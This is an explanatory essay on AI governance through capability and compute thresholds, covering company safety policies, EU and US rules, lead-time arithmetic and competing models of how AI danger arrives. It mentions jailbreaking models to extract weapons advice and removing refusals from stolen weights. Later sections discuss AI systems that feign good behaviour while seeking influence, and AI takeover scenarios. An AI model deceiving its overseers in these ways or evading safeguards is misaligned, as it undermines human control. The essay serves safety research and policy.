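# Threshold-triggered AI governance and the assumption that danger arrives at identifiable points

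## What a threshold trigger is and what it assumes

A threshold trigger is a rule that brings in stronger duties or safeguards when a measurement of an AI model passes a stated level. Below that level, most work continues as before. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and governments that regulate them, manage severe risks largely through such rules. The rules are usually meant to prevent large harms, such as a biological attack by people who could not have carried it out without AI help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

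The method suits AI development because developers can predict that a model built with more computation will be better in general, but not which particular skills it will have. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the head of the AI company Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A rule-maker therefore cannot list the dangerous models in advance, but can state a condition and a consequence, and then keep testing.

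### The five pieces

A threshold trigger consists of a quantity, a threshold value for that quantity, a measurement that shows whether a model has crossed it, a response, and a person or body that must act.

The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for the total computation used to train a model. *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, puts the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A developer can estimate the total before training begins. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has capabilities that make it a "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold.

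METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, drew up a similar list for company policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Its five components are limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR sets the limit at the highest level of capability that a developer can safely handle with its present safeguards, so better safeguards can raise it. Accountability matters because, under a voluntary policy, the company that tests a model is also the one that must act, and stands to lose money, if the model crosses the limit.

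A rule can use a threshold that isn't a number, or leave the threshold for an official to set. Under a US executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, for example, the director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

### Kinds of line

A compute threshold is a set number of operations used to train a model, such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold is a set level of what a model can do. For example, according to METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases any model that could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A risk threshold is a set level of likelihood and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett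 and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

A red line prohibits a capability, behaviour or use outright, regardless of safeguards. For example, a treaty could forbid states to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on such bans, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign's page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists more than 300.

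An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that finds that a model can help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then adds tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Companies publish such promises in their policies on severe risk, called frontier safety frameworks.

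Training compute and capability are both easy-to-measure proxies for danger. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. But damage also depends on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. Compute is the easiest to measure but the poorest guide to danger, so it should serve as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. Capability should be the main trigger for safeguards. Risk estimates measure the danger most directly, but they are still too unreliable to be used alone, so for now they are best used to help set capability thresholds. Practice has changed little since then. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, describes current threshold definitions as largely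 qualitative or capability-based.

### A worked example: expert advice on weapons

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained one if-then commitment from start to finish in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy think tank. He started with a hypothesis about expertise. Few people know how to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. One estimate in testimony to the US Congress was that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems from photographs of work in progress, would give that expertise to anyone with access to it.

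Karnofsky used this to derive a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model has crossed it if it can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

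The developer then needs two safeguards, because the advice can leak in two ways. Users can often talk a model out of its refusals, which is known as jailbreaking, so the developer must offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can also train the refusals away. The developer must therefore store the weights where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to get them.

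A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should delay deploying the model, or even storing it, until both are in place. Karnofsky noted that this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first signs that the tripwire is near.

Measurement is the hardest part of the example. The ideal experiment, which nobody could responsibly run, would give amateurs the model, basic equipment and enough time, and compare their success at making a weapon with a control group's. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat service, to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of chemistry and biology questions. These can help rule out the dangerous capability, because a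 model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a competent adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, since answering questions is far easier than coaching an amateur through months of laboratory work.

Karnofsky offered two remedies. The first was a safety buffer, under which the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for clear proof. The second was "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, which he proposed in a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). For instance, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer would have no harder test to run and should assume the danger may well be real.

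### From one company's policy to an international commitment

Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was placed at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that completed half of a set of tasks related to copying themselves and surviving without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training whenever a model's capabilities were about to outstrip its security measures.

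The policy also quantified its safety buffer. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, it would have four times as much effective compute at the next. That test would trigger, and reaching the danger level would still take about 1.5 times as much effective compute, which leaves a margin while evaluators finish their work.

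Six weeks later, the US government set compute thresholds in the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, now defunct. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023). Companies whose models exceeded a threshold had to report on their training plans, security and safety tests, but the order did not restrict the models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at a tenth of the general US threshold and imposes heavier duties above it.

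In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai agreed to set risk thresholds. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to state the point at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten its policy, after finding preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

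### Why the idea attracted support

Strong security and reliable safeguards are expensive, and delaying a useful model withholds its benefits. A trigger postpones the heaviest of these burdens until there is evidence of danger, but some work must start earlier because safeguards take time to build. Amodei told the 2023 summit that several Anthropic teams had already had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of having the level 3 measures ready by the time level 3 models arrived.

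The political attraction was at least as strong. In 2023, METR wrote its proposal for both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops where dangerous capabilities appear and continues elsewhere. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that people can support such a promise without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never can regard the promise as requiring little more than running some tests.

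However, that argument can return in another form. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says that if-then commitments partly avoid the need for prediction, because they settle who will act and how without anyone having to know when. But the paper also warns that parties may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. If no test can show that a condition has been met, the parties that accepted it have agreed on less than it seems.

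### Three claims inside the assumption

A threshold trigger assumes that danger is concentrated at some level of a measurable quantity, that people can locate that level beforehand, and that someone will notice a crossing in time to act. Setting one does not require forecasting dates. Any one of the three assumptions can be false while the others hold.

Concentration is most plausible in cases like the weapons adviser, where a lack of expertise is the one thing preventing a catastrophe. Even then, the dangerous level of capability depends on conditions outside the model. Strict controls on DNA synthesis, for example, might keep a weapon out of reach of an amateur with excellent advice. Other harms have no obvious threshold. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, and suggested that it might be better to watch for those incidents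 and respond to them. Anthropic's 2023 policy made a similar exclusion. It covered large-scale damage that a model causes directly, and a footnote described the broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect role as important but out of scope.

A developer has to define a threshold before any model has reached it. Biosafety levels refer to organisms that already exist, but Anthropic's higher levels referred to systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined level 3 and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

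Catching a crossing in time depends partly on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Testers who elicit poorly will judge a model to be below a threshold it has already passed, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Catching it in time also depends on lead time, the interval between noticing that a threshold is near and the danger becoming real. Amodei put the growth of available computation at eightfold a year. If effective compute grew at that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, which is ample time to switch on an existing safeguard but perhaps too little to invent one. The tests behind such a buffer also examine one model at a time, so they could miss the capabilities of a large collection of models working together, which Anthropic warned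 in its first policy might be hard to predict.

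## The conditions a threshold must meet to work as a trigger

A threshold trigger can fail even where danger begins at an identifiable level. For it to work, the measurement must track the danger, and people must be able to set the threshold in advance, know how far off the measurement may be, and have enough time to respond. Outsiders must be able to verify a crossing, and the party that measures must not be worse off for reporting honestly. An effective response must exist, and someone must be able to update the threshold.

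### What experts ask of a threshold

Experts endorse much of this list. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

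| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof (frequently updated) | 1.47 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
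| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents wanted thresholds that governments could enforce, but on average they were neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should settle the decision. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. Opinion also differed by sector on whether a company that crosses a capability threshold should notify an independent public body, with private-sector respondents averaging 0.5 and everyone else 1.33.

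The survey is better evidence of what experts want from thresholds than of whether thresholds work. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Some of the 45 participants in a parallel public consultation doubted that thresholds were suitable.

### Tracking the danger

If the measurement doesn't track the danger, the trigger will catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes both errors for training compute. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold assumes, and evaluators may be swamped with large models that have only benign capabilities. Developers can also improve a model by spending more compute when it answers questions,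 as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and that doesn't change the training total. Capability tests can miss how people will use a model after its release.

A rule can also weaken the link between a measurement and the danger it is meant to track, because once the measurement brings duties with it, companies have a reason to lower it without lowering the danger. Respondents to the Oxford Martin survey agreed that thresholds are open to this problem, known as Goodhart's law (1.20). Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, consider training compute thresholds hard to evade except through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one and gets similar performance from much less compute.

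### Placing the threshold in advance

The Frontier Model Forum argues for setting thresholds before development, because safeguards take time to build, so that developers, deployers and regulators can all act before a hazard appears. Setting thresholds early also makes decisions less ad hoc, since people would otherwise be arguing about where danger begins when a finished product is waiting for release.

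The 2025 paper *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives an example of a threshold that developers could set early. A model would cross it if, in 10 percent of attempts, it wrote code that spreads through a network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. According to the paper, experts looking at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded the threshold.

For some capabilities, nobody can yet say where the threshold should be or which safeguards it should trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which listed capabilities that might pose serious risks but for which the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present". Anthropic promised to keep assessing them, but added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance if defenders could use the same capabilities. Google DeepMind's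 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise expects thresholds to shift as society adapts to AI. Even for biological weapons, the best-studied case, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack as a key missing input.

### Knowing the measurement error

A test can miss a capability that an AI model has. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) mathematically model how often this would happen. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never raise a false alarm. Their estimate of an AI model's danger is therefore the highest level at which any test detects something, which could be too low but not too high.

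Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, which reflects how well the tests cover it. The chance of missing a crossing altogether is e⁻ᴬ, where A is the sensitivity added up from the threshold to the model's true level. In one illustration, the threshold is 5, models eventually reach 10, and the sensitivity is about 0.5 throughout. A is then 2.5, and the chance of a miss is just under 0.1. If the tests are sparser above level 6, so that sensitivity there falls to 0.1, A drops to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 0.4.

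The numbers are invented, but they show that a developer needs good tests above the threshold as well as below it. If the tests near the threshold miss a model, a harder test can still detect it. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of a miss exceeds 80 percent, even with excellent tests below it.

Some thresholds may fall within the margin of error of the best available measurement. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which refers to a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months. The post argues that estimates of the normal rate of progress are so rough that such an acceleration might be indistinguishable from noise.

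### Leaving enough lead time

The trigger must sit far enough below the dangerous level for the safeguards to be ready in time. Suppose that danger begins at level D and that capability grows by g points a month. The developer tests every a months, takes b months to decide and needs c months to build safeguards. The measurement error is s, and the developer wants a margin of k times that error. The trigger must then sit at or below

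D − g(a + b + c) − k·s

In an invented example, danger begins at a score of 100 (D) and scores rise by 4 points a month (g). Testing happens every two months, a decision takes one month and safeguards take three, so the score can rise 24 points in the six months before safeguards are in place. If the measurement error is 5 points and the safety margin is twice that, the highest safe trigger is 100 − 24 − 10 = 66.

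In the worst case, a model scores just under 66 and nothing happens, but the test has understated its level by 10, so its true level is almost 76. By the next test, two months later, the developer's newest model is at almost 84. It is at almost 88 when the developer decides to act, and at almost 100 when the safeguards are ready.

| Case | Growth per month | Months in all | Error | Highest safe trigger |
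|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 6 | 5 | 66 |
| Growth doubles | 8 | 6 | 5 | 42 |
| Safeguards already built | 4 | 3 | 5 | 78 |
| Error halves | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 71 |

Growth is the most important term in the formula and the one the developer knows least about. If growth doubled but the trigger stayed at 66, in the worst case the model would reach the dangerous level three months before the safeguards were ready. At 15 points a month, the formula puts the trigger at zero, so the safeguards would have to be in place from the start. The formula also assumes that capability grows by the same number of points each month. If capability instead multiplies at a steady rate, the buffer becomes a ratio, like the sixfold one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A sudden jump in capability between two tests could use up any buffer.

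Response times vary widely, and a trigger whose response is to start drafting a law would need a very large buffer. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 days passed between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while one US law it mentions, the Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021, took 435 days. The newsletter Transformer argued for passing a legal framework early, because waiting for a crossing and then legislating for 24 months could be too late. It also said too little was known to write particular thresholds into law, and favored making companies keep commitments they had drafted themselves.

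*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that safeguards can remain adequate even when capabilities change faster than institutions respond, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may delay deployment. In the formula, a developer that pauses sets its growth to zero while it builds safeguards, although its competitors may continue.

Developers can also look for early signs that a model is approaching a threshold. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous capability into precursors and reporting these to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests find them. In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early alert of this kind for cyberattack capability, that a revision in the next few months might reach the threshold itself, and that the company had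 sped up work on safeguards.

However, a precursor helps only if it reliably comes before the danger. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a minimum standard for claims of early warning, which requires researchers to test the alarm on training runs where the capability never appears, limit the rate of false alarms, and report how much notice the alarm gives. The paper does not claim its forecasting method works for the most advanced models. Most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and developers train each of the most advanced models only once, with no comparison run in which the capability was blocked.

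### Acting on a probability

Even a good test usually gives a probability of danger, so a rule-maker must decide what probability is high enough to require action. Users of weather forecasts have the same problem, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning forecasts, describes a standard solution that goes back to the 1950s. Precautions cost C whether or not a storm comes, and they prevent a loss of L if it does. If the probability of a storm is p, precautions prevent an average loss of p × L, so they are worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

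Suppose that safeguards for an AI model cost $50 million and would avert a loss of $10 billion. The developer should use them if the chance of the loss is above 0.5 percent, which is the cost divided by the loss. The chance of the loss is lower than the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, because someone must also use the capability to cause harm. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 1 percent. For a delay that costs $1 billion and averts the whole loss, the threshold is 10 percent. One danger can therefore justify several triggers, with cheap precautions starting at a much lower probability than expensive ones.

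Doctors reason in a similar way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a rule for the cases in between. The doctor does nothing below one probability, treats without further tests above a higher one, and investigates between the two.

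AI policies need the same distinction between "we cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" and "it has crossed". On the earlier scale, danger is at 100, the error is 5 and the margin is twice the error. Once a model scores 90, the developer can no longer rule out that it is dangerous, but cannot be confident that it is until it scores 110. If scores grow by 4 points a month, two companies with the same test and the same danger level could act five months apart because one uses 90 as its trigger and the other uses 110.

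*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends more testing when a result falls in between. If the margin of error around a result includes the intolerable level, evaluators should use a larger sample to narrow it. The decision rule may call for cheap safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. As *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) explains, the company treats a model as above a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below, and it released Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards on that basis.

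This choice also affects the quality of testing. A developer that must act whenever it can't rule out danger has a reason to improve its tests, because vague results cost it money, whereas one that must act only on proof of danger benefits from them. Yet the stricter rule can be triggered by every model, because no test can put an upper bound on what a model can do, as Anthropic admitted in 2023 and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) confirms. The rule therefore needs a stated probability, such as the 0.5 percent above, below which the developer may treat the danger as ruled out.

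### Outside checks and honest reporting

If only the developer can tell whether a threshold has been crossed, everyone else has to trust the developer. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcome Google's openness about its cyber alert but object that Google alone decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as check them.

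Outsiders can't verify a result from the published score alone, because they can't tell whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the capability. Schuett and colleagues suggest that verifiers will probably need information about the system, the risk assessments, the safeguards and the thresholds themselves. Their respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies (0.79) as verifiers.

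The developer also stands to lose money if it reports a crossing, and respondents agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They can do this without lying. Bova and colleagues describe how a team facing a deadline might dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. The test would have detected the crossing on time, but the developer would still treat the model as safer than it is. An independent judge removes some of this pressure, provided the judge doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

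### A response that works and a threshold that can move

If no adequate safeguard exists, a developer that crosses the threshold must either stop or continue without protection. Respondents gave moderate support to a pause in that situation (0.83). If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, developers also can't estimate c in the formula for lead time or work out where to set the trigger.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is meant to make companies do this planning early. A company that signs the code must describe the safeguards it would need at each risk tier and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. It must also run lighter tests during development, at points it defines by time, compute, user access or other measures. These steps give a company earlier notice, but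 describing a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. Bova and colleagues warn that developers who report only the risk left after safeguards can make a dangerous model look safe by relying on immature protections.

Thresholds also go out of date. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

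Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, but say legislators tend to leave it out. The final draft of SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill on advanced AI, allowed for inflation but included no other way to update its thresholds. Legislators may fear that an agency with the power to make updates will surprise companies, extend its own powers or lack the expertise to choose well. Arnold and Bernardo suggest scheduled reviews, a properly resourced agency and a statement of the law's purpose to limit how far updates can go.

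Those limits matter even more when a company updates its own policy. A developer whose model is about to cross a threshold has the best new evidence about whether the threshold is right, and the strongest motive to raise it. A review on a fixed date, or by an outside body, makes it easier to tell whether a change is meant to correct the threshold or to avoid the obligations that crossing it would trigger.

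### Thresholds set by convention

Arnold and Bernardo answer the complaint that danger rarely begins at an exact number by comparing AI thresholds to speed limits. Danger doesn't jump between 65 and 66 miles per hour, yet governments set a limit because most things they regulate vary continuously and a rule has to start somewhere. A clear limit also helps people coordinate, because drivers know what to do and police know when to stop them without having to agree on what speed is dangerous.

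The comparison answers the complaint about exactness. In the worked example, a trigger at 64 is hardly different from one at 66, and a figure that every company accepts is better than a slightly more accurate one that they dispute. But 66 was the highest safe value, so if every company agreed on 90, they would all act too late. Convention can settle where to put the trigger only within the range that the danger and the lead time allow.

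Speed limits also meet most of the other conditions unusually well. A driver can read the car's speed at any moment and brake within seconds, police can measure it independently, and accident records show whether the limit needs to change. An AI developer, by contrast, tests at intervals and may need months to respond, and there are no accident records for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Coordination also requires people to agree on when someone has crossed the threshold. Training compute makes this easier, because models usually differ so much in compute that a developer can tell whether a rule covers it. Experts can argue for longer about a capability test. Arnold and Bernardo, like Koessler and colleagues, would therefore use compute as a first filter and then test capability.

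## Three ways danger could arrive and what each means for a trigger

The formula for lead time put danger at a single level, D. This treats danger as a step, where AI is safe until it reaches D and then suddenly isn't. Danger could also be a ramp, where every gain in capability adds some risk, or a build-up, where harm accumulates from many systems, uses and handovers of authority, none of them decisive. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of a book on AI takeover, argues that even mildly different accounts of how AI could take over call for substantially different policies.

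### What a trigger can do in each case

A trigger works best when danger arrives as a step, provided that someone knows roughly where the step is. A trigger set far enough below the step gives full protection, though setting it too low causes some delay. A trigger set above the step gives no protection, which could be catastrophic.

If danger rises steadily, like a ramp, the trigger's exact placement matters less. Suppose that every 10 points on a capability scale add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Moving the trigger from 66 to 76 then adds 0.1 points of risk, which is bad but doesn't turn a safe situation into a disastrous one. A developer can use several triggers, each bringing in stronger safeguards, and decide how much risk the benefits justify. However, even models below the lowest trigger carry some risk.

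Risk can build up over time without setting off a trigger based only on its current level. If AI brings a steady 2 percent hazard of catastrophe a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 percent. A trigger set at 5 percent a year would never fire, because the yearly hazard stays at 2 percent.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in ten years | When a trigger at 5% a year fires |
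|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% | 18% | Never |
| Steady 4.9% | 39% | Never |
| 2%, rising by 0.5 points a year | 36% | After six years |

When the hazard rises, the trigger eventually fires, but by then there is a 19 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened. Testing one system at a time makes the problem worse. If 20 systems each contribute 0.1 percent a year to the steady 2 percent, each is at a fiftieth of the trigger level.

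A trigger based on the running total would do better. At 2 percent a year, the accumulated chance passes 5 percent after about two and a half years. But someone would have to estimate and add up the risk from every company and every use, and risk estimates are unreliable even for a single model.

The hazard is also steady only if one year's harm doesn't make the next year more dangerous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A build-up can therefore end in a sudden collapse, and a trigger that waits for the collapse will fire too late.

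### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold a step view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into a period before AI can kill everyone and a period after. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that people can observe their failures and learn from them in the first period, but a failure in the second kills the observers.

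This kind of step doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to the defence of France in 1940. The French had built the heavily fortified Maginot Line but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In effect, they relied on a trigger with a known lead time. The Germans got through fast enough to win, and France had no second try. The invasion was continuous, one battalion after another, but France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next.

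Yudkowsky also argues that nobody can safely test an AI system that is capable enough to be lethal. Researchers have to experiment on weaker systems, and a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't win. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Soares thus accept that danger is concentrated at some level, but they don't accept that people can locate that level beforehand or count on noticing in time when it is crossed. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody wise would try to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humanity, with anything like today's methods.

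Much of the disagreement is about how far lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay accepts that there will be a first critical try, but says that people can learn from experiments before it. It says the essay doesn't settle how much they can learn, which is a quantitative question. An objection in the LessWrong thread *Contra Collier on IABIED* is that without a radical discontinuity, the argument for doom may be plausible but isn't certain. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions left open by the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED).

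### Whether an unknown step calls for a very low line

The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more rewards, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung is the top. A critic might conclude that a trigger is useless because nobody knows where to set it. Defenders of the step view can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to set it very low.

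The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Suppose today's best models score 100 and the step is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. The chance that a line is above the step is 50 percent for a line at 150, 10 percent at 110, and 1 percent at 101. A lower line is therefore safer even though nobody has found the step. But a line at 101 allows almost no further progress. It also can't work by triggering safeguards, because nobody could test whether they would hold beyond the step. So it has to be a prohibition, and enforcing it would take something like the monitoring of AI chips that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. If the line is drawn in compute, it must also come down as algorithms improve.

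The reply also assumes that danger may well arrive in a step. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that the ladder comparison makes sense if passing one threshold means "game over", but says that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest this. But that experience is weak evidence against a step, because progress below the threshold would look much the same whether or not passing it led to disaster.

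Even a small chance of a sudden jump in danger could justify setting a low threshold. Under the cost-to-loss rule from weather forecasting, a 0.1 percent chance would be enough if halting progress cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are only personal judgments, since they can't be based on a record of similar events or a precise model. They also believe that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So the case for a very low threshold depends on whether a government may act on a probability it can't properly estimate.

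### Losing influence by degrees

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure than goals they can't. For example, it might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. At first, people notice such problems and improve the measures, but eventually society becomes too complex for them to keep up. Meanwhile, many people get richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thought there might be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

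In this part of the story, Christiano rejects the idea that danger is concentrated at one level and that people will notice it in time. His argument also means that, by Goodhart's law, a trigger could become less reliable as AI systems get better at satisfying the measures it uses.

The second half of the essay does contain a step. Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well for as long as that helps them get it. Eventually, society could depend on automated systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster could then set off such a failure. The danger here depends on how heavily society relies on these systems, which no test of a single model can measure. Good safety work could even hide the danger, because people who catch every small failure may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

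Christiano doesn't propose a trigger for either half. He presents both as what happens if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. He also mentions a large-scale effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines, but says it could be very expensive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labor. If AI does most of the work, that need disappears, and voting, striking and boycotting have less effect. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

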